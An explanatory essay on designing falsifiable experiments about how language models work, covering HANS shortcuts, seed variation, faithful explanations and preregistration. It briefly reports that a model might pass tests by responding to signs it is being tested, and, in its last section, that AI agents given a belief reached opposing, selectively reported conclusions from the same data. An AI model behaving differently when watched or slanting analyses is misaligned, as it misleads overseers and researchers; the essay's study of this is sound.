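# Designing experiments that test how language models work

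## What test-set accuracy leaves unknown about a language model

Experiments on how language models work test explicit claims about what a model relies on, represents or computes. Two examples are "this model decides whether one sentence follows from another by checking whether the words match" and "this component carries out the comparison". Each is a hypothesis about how the model works, provided that some result could contradict it. Researchers usually judge a model by its test-set accuracy, the share of held-out test items that it answers correctly. Accuracy is useful and easy to measure, but it cannot show whether either claim is true, because two models can reach the same score by different means and then behave differently on inputs outside the test set.

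### How developers build and test a language model

A language model computes which piece of text is likely to come next. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For example, after "The judge read the", a model might give "letter" a probability of 0.12 and "banana" a probability close to zero. To generate text, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

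A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from those of the layer below. The numbers computed along the way for a particular input are the model's internal states, or activations. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they stay the same for every input. Large models have many billions of them. Nearly all current language models also use attention, an operation that calculates, for each token, how much to draw on the internal states of other tokens. In "The doctor who met the lawyers is tired", attention lets the model use information from "doctor" when it computes the list for "is".

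A language model's weights are not written by hand but learned in training, which starts from random weights. An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, computes a loss (a number that grows as the probability of that token shrinks) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Developers first do this on a very large body of text, which is called pre-training, and often follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples of one task. Each complete training of a model is a training run, and two runs of the same recipe still differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the examples. Training produces a working program whose methods no programmer chose, so researchers need experiments to find out what those methods are.

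To measure the outcome of training, developers hold back some examples and then score the trained model on them. Different groups compare their models on benchmarks, which are tasks with a fixed set of such examples and a scoring rule.

Much of the evidence on what test scores leave unknown comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. The first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis, which here does not mean a hypothesis about a model. The standard labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. In MNLI, a widely used NLI dataset, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me", while living in Carrollton is neutral towards having a house there. People do this task without effort, and it seems to require understanding both sentences.

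### Why no test set is complete

Serrano's doctoral dissertation, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (2024), starts from a pattern in natural language processing (NLP). Researchers introduce a new kind of model with better scores, and later work finds that it is biased, that its output degenerates, or that it performs poorly when moved between two domains that look alike. Serrano sees the delay in finding these flaws as a symptom of how little the field understands its models.

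She argues that for complex tasks, no set of test items and scoring rules can capture everything people want to be true of a model. The list of things they want has no natural end, the right weights between them are unknown, and no collection of items represents the full range of inputs. If a complete test did exist, running the model on it would reveal all its strengths and shortcomings, and nobody would need to look inside. In practice, some inputs that matter will lie outside the test. A score carries over to them only if the model handles them in the same way as the tested ones, which is an assumption about how the model works. Knowing how it actually works can replace this assumption. For example, if a model judges pairs of sentences by word overlap, anyone can predict its answer to a new pair.

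Serrano distinguishes whether an explanation of a model is accurate from whether people find it helpful, since a false explanation may be perfectly clear to its readers.

Part of the argument comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* traces the need for explanation to "incompleteness" in how people specify a problem, which it distinguishes from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, whereas incompleteness produces an error of unknown size. In one of the paper's examples, a clinical system optimises cholesterol control, but its designers have left out whether patients will keep to the treatment.

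If a model scores 84% on about 10,000 test items, the margin of error is roughly 0.7 percentage points either way. This margin accounts for chance in which items were drawn from the source, but not for how the model would perform on kinds of input that the source rarely produces.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also said that explanation is unnecessary when unacceptable results have no serious consequences, or when people trust a system, despite its imperfections, because it has long been studied and used in practice. Their examples include sorting letters by postal code. So the argument applies only where failures have serious consequences and many inputs are untested.

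Testing on held-out items does not solve the problem either. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of programs that detect fake news and sarcasm, considers the common practice of training on 80% of a dataset and testing on the other 20%. If the length of a text correlates with its label, it does so in both parts, and a model that has learned only about length will do well on the test. Length is then a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer on common data without the ability the task is meant to require. The shortcut is exposed when the model is tested on out-of-distribution data, which differ from its training data. A model's generalisation is how it behaves on such data.

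### Equal scores, different behaviour

The classic demonstration is dated, as it used models from 2019 and earlier. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that natural language inference (NLI) models followed rules about the form of sentences instead of their meaning. They named three such rules and counted how often each gave the right answer in MNLI's training data.

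| Rule: answer "entailment" when the second sentence ... | A pair on which the rule fails | Training pairs for / against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 / 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
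| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

Accuracy could not expose the rules because so few pairs go against them. Of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, 261 go against the broadest rule. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about seven such pairs, and a model that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

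McCoy's group therefore wrote a test in which such pairs were common. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates. The rule in question gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The group chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible. They used verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar words could not explain a failure. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and chance accuracy is 50%.

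The strongest of the four models tested was BERT, which is pre-trained to fill in masked words and which McCoy's group fine-tuned on MNLI. It scored 84.1% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, all four models were almost always right where the rules gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where the rules gave the wrong one. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers also did about equally well on both labels, so HANS was not simply too hard.

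McCoy and colleagues were right to conclude only that the models' behaviour was consistent with the three rules, because BERT did not apply the overlap rule uniformly. It was right 39% of the time when the premise joined two people with "and" ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist") and the second sentence wrongly had one seeing the other, but 0% of the time when the second sentence swapped subject and object. Earlier work had found that the same pre-trained BERT did well on tasks that require telling subjects from objects, so the errors were not simply due to a lack of grammatical knowledge. The more likely cause was MNLI, which gave the model little reason to use that knowledge. Retraining on MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like pairs brought most of the models to high scores on HANS.

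The result has held up for models of this kind. *UNMASK* (2026) fine-tuned BERT again in the standard way and found average accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three groups of HANS items where the rules fail. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment, when the correct figure is 50%. Across the three training runs in *UNMASK*, the standard deviation for the overlap items was 9.8 points, larger than the average for those items, so some runs must have done much better than others.

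In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the runs used the same pre-trained weights, data and settings, and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set of 9,815 pairs, which served as the test, so accuracy barely distinguished them. On average, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

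The runs differed on HANS. Results were reasonably consistent in five of its six main categories, but accuracy on the overlap items where the rule fails ranged from 5% to 55%. For subject-object swaps, such as whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A developer could not have used the MNLI scores to tell the best of these runs from the worst. McCoy and colleagues thought it likely that training can end at many different settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well.

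Later work supports that reading. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues, who measured the loss at weight settings between those of two runs. The loss stayed low for some pairs of runs and rose for others, which meant the two runs in those pairs were in separate basins. Grouping the 100 runs by basin gave essentially the same split as grouping them by their scores on the overlap items. The good and bad runs had settled on different solutions, since a little noise around a shared solution would not have produced that pattern.

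### Whether the gap persists in current models

Broad pre-training has not closed the gap in current large language models (LLMs), which are larger and newer than BERT and usually take on a task from a written instruction, without fine-tuning on it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight LLMs on MNLI and on ANLI, an NLI dataset whose annotators deliberately wrote second sentences that fooled strong models. Three of the LLMs scored within half a point of one another on MNLI but nearly 24 points apart on ANLI.

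A lower score on ANLI could merely mean that ANLI is harder. The more telling part of the study removed all the nouns from both sentences. Human readers find many such items difficult or impossible to label, so a model that still does well must be using something other than the full meaning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how much of its above-chance performance a model retained,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

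where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the score on altered ones and $c$ the score from guessing, one third for three labels. A fall from 90% to about 62% would give an $R$ of 50. For models that supply scores for each answer, they also corrected for a side effect of the damaged input, which pushed some models towards giving one label to nearly everything.

| Model | MNLI accuracy (%) | ANLI accuracy (%) | R on MNLI without nouns | R on ANLI without nouns |
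|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68 | 14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |

Without the nouns, the first three models kept around two thirds of their MNLI performance and a much smaller share on ANLI. Size made little difference, since the two OLMo models, trained on the same data, kept nearly equal shares on MNLI. The pattern also appeared on 368 newly written items that could not have been in any model's training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute it to cues that remain in MNLI-style sentences when the nouns are removed.

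The exception is Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasons at length before answering. It kept almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This result comes from one model on 400 items per task, without the correction for lopsided answers, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis themselves advise caution. Still, many of the strongest current systems reason before answering, and the result for direct answers may not carry over to them unchanged.

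Results also still vary between training runs. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned LLMs repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and found significant differences in both overall accuracy and individual answers. The nearest modern counterpart to the 100 BERTs is the set of 278 small models that Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained for *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. The models differed only in their seeds and were trained on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities that were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, and tested it on questions that mixed the two regions.

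The final pre-training losses of all 278 models lay within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Lower loss was only weakly associated with better generalisation (a correlation of −0.41). Choosing models by loss hardly helped, since only 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well. The median model reached 0.89 on held-out questions of the kind it had trained on, and models that failed on mixed questions did as well on these as those that succeeded. These are toy models on an artificial task, so the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about commercial LLMs. The experiment extends the BERT result by showing that luck can enter in pre-training, which almost nobody can afford to repeat for a large model.

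### Whether better benchmarks would be enough

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorted their concerns about evaluation into 22 kinds, including cues that let a model succeed without the intended reasoning. Schlangen (2021) argues in *Targeting the Benchmark* that a benchmark has value if the task requires some ability of competent language users and the dataset represents the task faithfully. A high score directly shows only that the type of learning algorithm used can model that dataset. Further argument is needed to conclude that the model can do the task, and that it has the ability the task is meant to require.

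Either step can fail. Schlangen's example is visual question answering, where a program answers questions about a picture. Soon after the first large dataset appeared in 2015, researchers found that models without access to the pictures were competitive on it. Schlangen noted that people may need the ability to do the task, while a model can do well using statistical regularities that people would never notice. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying example from medicine, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues. Models with top scores at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays were often picking up artefacts particular to a hospital, such as the presence of medical devices, so their scores partly measured where the X-rays came from.

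Part of Schlangen's analysis is dated. When he wrote it, benchmarks usually supplied the training data as well as the test, and he contrasted this with intelligence tests, which people take without having learned from the test's items. An LLM that works from an instruction is closer to a person taking an intelligence test, but Schlangen's two links still need defending.

There is still a good case for benchmarks even if all of this is true. A defender would say that models that do well on one broad benchmark tend to do well on others, so an average over many tasks is a decent forecast of average performance on the next one, and most users care about the average. Biecek and colleagues, who want a separate discipline for the study of trained models, concede that progress under benchmarks was real and that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 in ways that mattered to users. Broader training also leaves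 fewer inputs unfamiliar, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that large and diverse pre-training data improve out-of-distribution generalisation. HANS, which exposed the overlap rule, is itself a test set, which suggests that the remedy is more and better tests rather than a theory of how the model works. Biecek and colleagues themselves note that doctors used aspirin for over seven decades before anyone discovered how it works.

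Average accuracy across a broad range of tests is enough for some purposes, such as choosing a model for many small, varied jobs where a mistake does little harm and a person will notice it.

An average score doesn't show which inputs a model will get wrong. Across the 100 BERTs, a run's MNLI score predicted its performance on further MNLI-like pairs to within about a point, but not whether it could handle a swapped subject and object. A user who checks contracts, for example, might regularly need the model to distinguish "the buyer indemnifies the seller" from "the seller indemnifies the buyer". Correlations between benchmark scores show that a model that is better overall is usually better elsewhere too, but they don't show where its remaining errors lie.

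MNLI leaves out endlessly many sentence pairs, and McCoy's group knew which ones to write for HANS because they had a specific guess about how the models were getting their answers. Designing better tests of this kind therefore depends on studying how models work, which the tests are supposed to make unnecessary.

Biecek and colleagues make two further points against the suggestion that enough testing could make a model safe without an understanding of its mechanism. Testers can cover only the conditions they anticipate, and the worst failures may occur under other conditions. A model might also pass because training made it respond to signs that it was being tested. Their position paper offers arguments and other people's examples rather than new measurements. The first point is much stronger in general because it applies to any model and any test. Neither point shows that explaining a model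 would work better than testing it. An explanation can be wrong, or correct but useless for forecasting, and researchers have to check it against behaviour that it did not already fit.

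## Stating a hypothesis that can fail, before seeing the results

Researchers can test an explanation of a language model only if some behaviour would contradict it. Many claims about models don't meet this condition. Serrano gives the example "this model displays gender bias". Researchers can't test this claim until they decide which outputs count as bias, on which inputs and compared with what. She considers this step harder in research on how models work than in many other areas of NLP, because researchers often start without knowing what would verify the claim.

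### Four kinds of claim

The suspicion behind HANS, that a model judges entailment by word overlap, can become at least four claims that need different experiments. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the claim is about | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model answers "entailment" more often when the sentences share words, whether or not one follows from the other. | Answers to items that vary overlap and entailment separately |
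| Content of internal states | The activations at layer 12 contain the number of shared words. | A probe (a small classifier trained on those activations) that recovers the number for new sentences |
| Mechanism | Two attention components at layer 12 match the words, and the answer depends on the result. | An intervention that alters the output of those components and changes the answer as predicted |
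| Origin in training | The model relies on overlap because few of its training pairs go against the rule. | Models trained on altered data, compared with models trained on the original data |

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Many different computations could produce the same answers, so behaviour alone does not reveal the mechanism. A probe may recover the number of shared words from the activations even if that number never affects an answer. An intervention can show that the answer depends on two components, but not why training produced them. When McCoy's group retrained models on HANS-like pairs, the models' scores rose. This was evidence about the training data, but it did not show which components had changed.

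### Which models the claim covers

The claim also needs a scope, which may be one checkpoint (the saved weights of one training run at one moment), every run of one training recipe, or language models in general. "This model gets nearly all subject-object swaps wrong" was true of some of the 100 BERTs and false of others, so a researcher who had trained only one could not have said anything reliable about the recipe. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends training each model from several random starts and treating a result first of all as a result about the data and set-up that produced it.

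Broad claims are much easier to refute than to establish. In *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, Trott uses the philosopher's example that a single black swan disproves "all swans are white". Similarly, one checkpoint that succeeds would disprove "no language model can tell subjects from objects", but a thousand that fail would not prove it.

Even specifying one checkpoint takes some care with commercial models, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks researchers to record the exact version identifier and the date of access.

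### Making a vague claim refutable

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, improved a vague claim in stages. They began with the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how deep neural networks function. A neuron is one of the numbers in a network's internal states, and it is feature-selective if it responds mainly to one feature of the input, such as curves in a picture. No result could count against this claim, because nobody can say what a network without that foundation would look like.

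Their next version predicts that if selectivity is important, researchers will find selective neurons. This claim is falsifiable, since a search could find none, but it is weak because some selective neurons would turn up by chance and might do nothing. A better version predicts the result of a specific experiment: if selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy, then ablating selective neurons (setting them to zero) will lower accuracy.

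The strongest version of a hypothesis specifies where the damage should appear and how large it should be. For example, ablating curve neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selectively those neurons respond to curves. The hypothesis should also come with a rival, such as that the network represents curves as a pattern spread over many neurons. If the rival is right, removing the pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

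Leavitt and Morcos claim too much when they present this last version as separating necessity from sufficiency. Both experiments remove something, which shows only whether the trained network depends on what was removed. They make a similar point earlier in the paper: ablating single neurons cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. To find that out, they had trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, and the networks largely managed without selectivity.

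The paper is from 2020 and draws mostly on image models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates later work on mechanisms more highly, because the claims in that work are more often weakly or moderately falsifiable. It still finds that a properly refutable claim would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success, and that these are hard to provide with current methods.

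One remedy is to set a numerical threshold for each claim before the analysis, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) did in its study of small language models. A claim that misses its threshold has failed, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. Some of the study's most useful findings came from such failures. For example, one method's estimates of the effects of interventions ran opposite to the measured effects late in training.

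### Faithful and plausible explanations

Leavitt and Morcos also recount the history of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomized all of a network's weights and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps tended to follow the edges in a picture, which people also notice, so they looked right whatever the network was doing.

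In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that people confuse. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces people. They worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the program made the prediction.

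An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanations. They also rule out comparing explanations with the correct answers, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

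They think a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness is not much use. Every explanation simplifies, so some input will always contradict the claim that it is faithful everywhere. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Serrano's study of attention drew this kind of conclusion when it found that attention weights are a noisy guide to how much each part of the input affects a model's output.

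A hypothesis that is true only to a degree can still be falsified if the researcher fixes that degree in advance, for example by claiming that word overlap will predict the model's answer on at least 90% of new pairs of simple sentences. Otherwise, almost any failure can be redescribed afterwards as partial success.

### A worked example with three rival explanations

Researchers often test a claim only against the null hypothesis, which is usually that the factor under test has no effect. Trott says this can be as uninformative as showing that an anvil breaks more glass cups than a feather. A researcher who is free to choose the setup can usually find one in which the expected effect appears. Trott recommends strong inference, the biophysicist John Platt's term for designing an experiment in which competing theories predict different results, so that any result counts against one of them.

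In this invented example, a researcher suspects that a chat model says "yes" to entailment questions when the two sentences share words. She limits the claim to one dated version of the model and to short English sentences about two people. She then needs operationalisations, the measurable quantities that stand for her concepts. Overlap is high if every word of the second sentence appears in the first, and low if none does. The yes-rate is the percentage of replies that begin with "yes" when she words the question the same way each time.

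She then names two rival hypotheses. One is that the model follows syntax, which here means working out who did what to whom. The other is that it answers yes when unsure, which predicts nothing until she decides what counts as unsure. In a pilot on other pairs, she has the model choose between two lettered options, "follows" and "does not follow", and then swaps their order. She counts the model as unsure about a pair if the swap changes its choice. This happens for most pairs, except those where the second sentence just repeats part of the first.

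Crossing overlap with entailment gives four groups of pairs. Each one below starts from "The lawyer visited the doctor yesterday."

| | High overlap, entailed | High overlap, not entailed | Low overlap, entailed | Low overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence | The lawyer visited the doctor. | The doctor visited the lawyer. | An attorney went to see a physician. | A physician went to see an attorney. |
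| Predicted yes-rate if it says yes when words are shared | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Predicted yes-rate if it follows syntax | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Predicted yes-rate if it says yes when unsure | 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

All three explanations predict 95% for the high-overlap pairs that are entailed, so these pairs cannot favour any of them. They are still worth including, because a low yes-rate would count against all three and might mean that the model had misunderstood the question. The high-overlap pairs that are not entailed separate the syntax explanation from the other two, whose predictions differ by only five points. The low-overlap pairs separate those two, which predict 10% and 90%. If she had tested only high-overlap pairs, as HANS does, she could have mistaken a model that says yes when unsure for one that matches words.

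Accuracy would not have shown the difference either. With equal numbers of pairs in each group, a model that matches words would score 50% and one that says yes when unsure would score about 51%.

The syntax prediction also assumes that the model treats "attorney" and "lawyer" as synonyms. If it doesn't, it could follow syntax perfectly and still answer "no" on the low-overlap pairs. So she first tests the synonyms on their own and drops any that the model gets wrong.

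Among pairs that are not entailed, her hypothesis predicts a yes-rate 85 percentage points higher when overlap is high than when it is low, while both rival hypotheses predict no difference. Finally, she writes down that a gap below 50 points will refute her hypothesis.

Suppose the yes-rates, in table order, are 97%, 70%, 85% and 30%. The gap is 40 points, less than the 50 she required, so her hypothesis fails. The rival hypotheses also fail in their simple forms. A model that follows syntax should not say yes to 70% of the swapped sentences, and a model that says yes when unsure should do so for far more than 30% of the low-overlap pairs that are not entailed. The model seems to use both overlap and meaning. Without the 50-point rule, she could have truthfully reported that shared words raise the yes-rate by 40 points and presented this as confirmation.

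One study shows how naming rival explanations can change a conclusion. When a program written by a language model fails its tests, developers often show the model the failed program and the test results and ask it to try again. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) considered two reasons, besides the content of this feedback, why the next attempt might succeed: any fresh attempt might have succeeded, or any extra text of the same shape might have helped.

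The study covered 290 pairs of a task and a small model in which all eight earlier attempts had failed the public tests. Every condition allowed the same number of new attempts. Models solved 8 of the 290 when they saw only their failed code, and 11 when they also saw generic bullet points. They solved 26 when they saw the code and the real test results, but they also solved 26 when they started over with no feedback.

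Adding test results to the failed code more than tripled the number of solutions, but discarding the failed code and starting again did equally well in this experiment. İşcan limits the conclusion to Python tasks and three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and does not treat the tie as proof that the two methods are equally good.

### Writing the plan down first

Researchers preregister a study by recording its hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, usually on a public website that time-stamps the record. The practice is long established in medicine and more recent in psychology. A large project reported in 2015 repeated published psychology studies. Vaccaro recounts that 97% of the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did.

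van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration, and proposed questions for NLP experiments. The answers below continue the invented example.

| Question, in shortened form | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are the hypotheses and key assumptions? | The model says yes when words are shared; it knows the synonyms used. |
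| What varies? | Word overlap and entailment |
| What is the outcome, and how is it measured? | Yes-rate, from the first word of the reply |
| Is there one condition or more? | Four groups of pairs, one wording of the question |
| What are the parameter settings? | One dated model version, with randomness in choosing tokens switched off |
| Which data, with what split, and why? | New pairs written after the pilot, so that none has influenced the hypothesis |
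| How will the results be analysed? | A gap below 50 points refutes the hypothesis; replies that begin with neither "yes" nor "no" count as "no". |

Van Miltenburg and colleagues add questions for error analysis, where researchers read a model's mistakes. The questions cover what errors the researchers expect, how they will choose the outputs to read, and how they will check that the judges agree. Researchers who use the general form on the website AsPredicted also state their planned sample size, so that nobody keeps collecting data until the result looks right.

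The plan separates confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory work, which looks for patterns that might suggest one. Data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also test it. In the example, the researcher now suspects that shared words matter mostly when the second sentence does not follow, because overlap added 40 points in those pairs and only 12 in pairs where the second sentence does follow. She got this idea from the four yes-rates, so she needs to test it on new pairs, or on pairs that she set aside at the start and has not looked at.

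Small choices matter because each may be reasonable and still change the result. Suppose she had tried four wordings of the question, three ways of counting shared words and two ways of treating unclear replies, which makes 24 analyses. If overlap had no effect and each analysis had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71.$$

The figure assumes that the analyses are independent. Hers would share data, so the true chance would be lower but still well above 5%. Statistical corrections for many comparisons help only if she reports all 24 analyses. She could go wrong even if she is honest. The statisticians Gelman and Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which a researcher runs only one analysis but would have chosen another if the data had looked different.

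Vaccaro used anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate towards it, to demonstrate the problem. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of mentioning the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment. On her scale, zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could have found human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on the version. Counting each question as a separate version somewhat exaggerates this spread, since most studies would average over the five questions. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models show anchoring.

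### What preregistration changed in studies from 2026

In recent studies of language models, preregistration often kept on record a result that researchers could easily have left out. *Not One Belief* (2026) predicted that a measure taken from a model's internal states would forecast its accuracy after misleading persuasion better than its stated confidence would. The advantage was 0.06, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The paper also predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell by 0.17. It reported both failed predictions and labelled nearly everything else exploratory.

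*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) registered competing accounts of how models handle four human motives, and the results that would decide between them. The evidence supported one account for two of the motives and a different one for the other two. Because the plan covered all four, the team could not present the result for either pair as the whole finding.

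Teams do not always follow the plans they register. The registered plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out needed medical information, was to score every response in the main run and exclude pilot data. But 540 of the 785 scores from the detailed evaluation came from a pilot, and only 245 of the 3,600 main responses received such a score. The team also changed how they treated empty replies from GPT-5.2. Under the registered rule, five of the six models met the criterion for harmful omission and GPT-5.2 did not. The paper discloses these changes by listing the registered analyses beside those the team ran.

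Smaller departures from the plan are common. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), so many answers were at the top or bottom of the scale that the planned statistical tests no longer suited the data, so the researchers added other tests and reported the change. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) allowed only one change of graphics card, before the first replication run.

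It is harder to say how much preregistration improves results overall. Vaccaro cites evidence from psychology that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if preregistration works, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

### Whether exploration has to come first

Many researchers object that they cannot state a good hypothesis before looking at the data, and preregistering a poorly motivated hypothesis does not improve it. Gelman and Loken themselves wrote of their applied work that "our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time." Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that the objection applies to NLP, where much of the field has observed effects that no theory explains.

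The objection is right about the order of work, and preregistration allows exploring first. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of models trained on about as much language as a child hears, used a pilot to form four hypotheses and then registered them. For the main hypotheses, the predicted effect had to appear in all nine combinations of training settings, which ruled out reporting only the best one. The paper also reports the registered tests before the exploratory ones.

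Some work can stay exploratory as long as readers know that it is. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) states that the study was not confirmatory and had no registered hypotheses.

Following up an exploratory finding is also cheaper in language model research than in most sciences, since new test items cost far less than new patients. What the follow-up shows depends on how much the new data differ from the old. İşcan confirmed earlier findings on newly generated programs for the same tasks, and so did not claim to have replicated them on other tasks. In a small sample of different tasks, the comparison between real test results and generic bullet points reversed.

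### Whether secret reruns make preregistration worthless

The other objection is that a registration proves little when a researcher can run the experiment in private, keep the version that works and then register it. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see no clear benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs "$1 and 30 seconds". *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning in language models, used less than five dollars of computing. Its authors disclosed in their registration that they had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks.

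Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make preregistration more necessary, because cost no longer keeps researchers from trying every version. Her template asks how many prompts and models the team tried during development and whether those trials shaped the hypotheses. A dishonest researcher can still lie, but the lie is then on record and someone may discover it. She also argues that publishing the code is not enough, because it lets others repeat the final experiment but does not show how many versions came before it.

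She is right about the need, but the objection about proof still holds. A time stamp shows when someone filed a plan, but it can't prove that nobody had already run the experiment. The record is even weaker evidence if the researchers keep it themselves. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) states openly that "pre-registered" there means a dated file in the project's own repository.

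Researchers can offer better protection by testing on something they could not have tried the experiment on before registering it, such as a model released afterwards or items that another group wrote later. They can also register many versions of the experiment and promise to report every one, so that they gain nothing by picking the best. Low cost also helps sceptics, who can often test a result on new items for a few dollars.

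### AI agents as experimenters

AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps, have made unreported analyses a more serious problem. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents datasets on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the question. Every agent was told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

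Agents with opposing beliefs reached different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as each side chose what to try next, and diverged further when each picked a final report.

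Reviewing the reports would not have exposed the problem. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts passed 31, although the experts agreed with one another only modestly. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone could run nearly 60 of them for $100 and publish only the one with the result they wanted.

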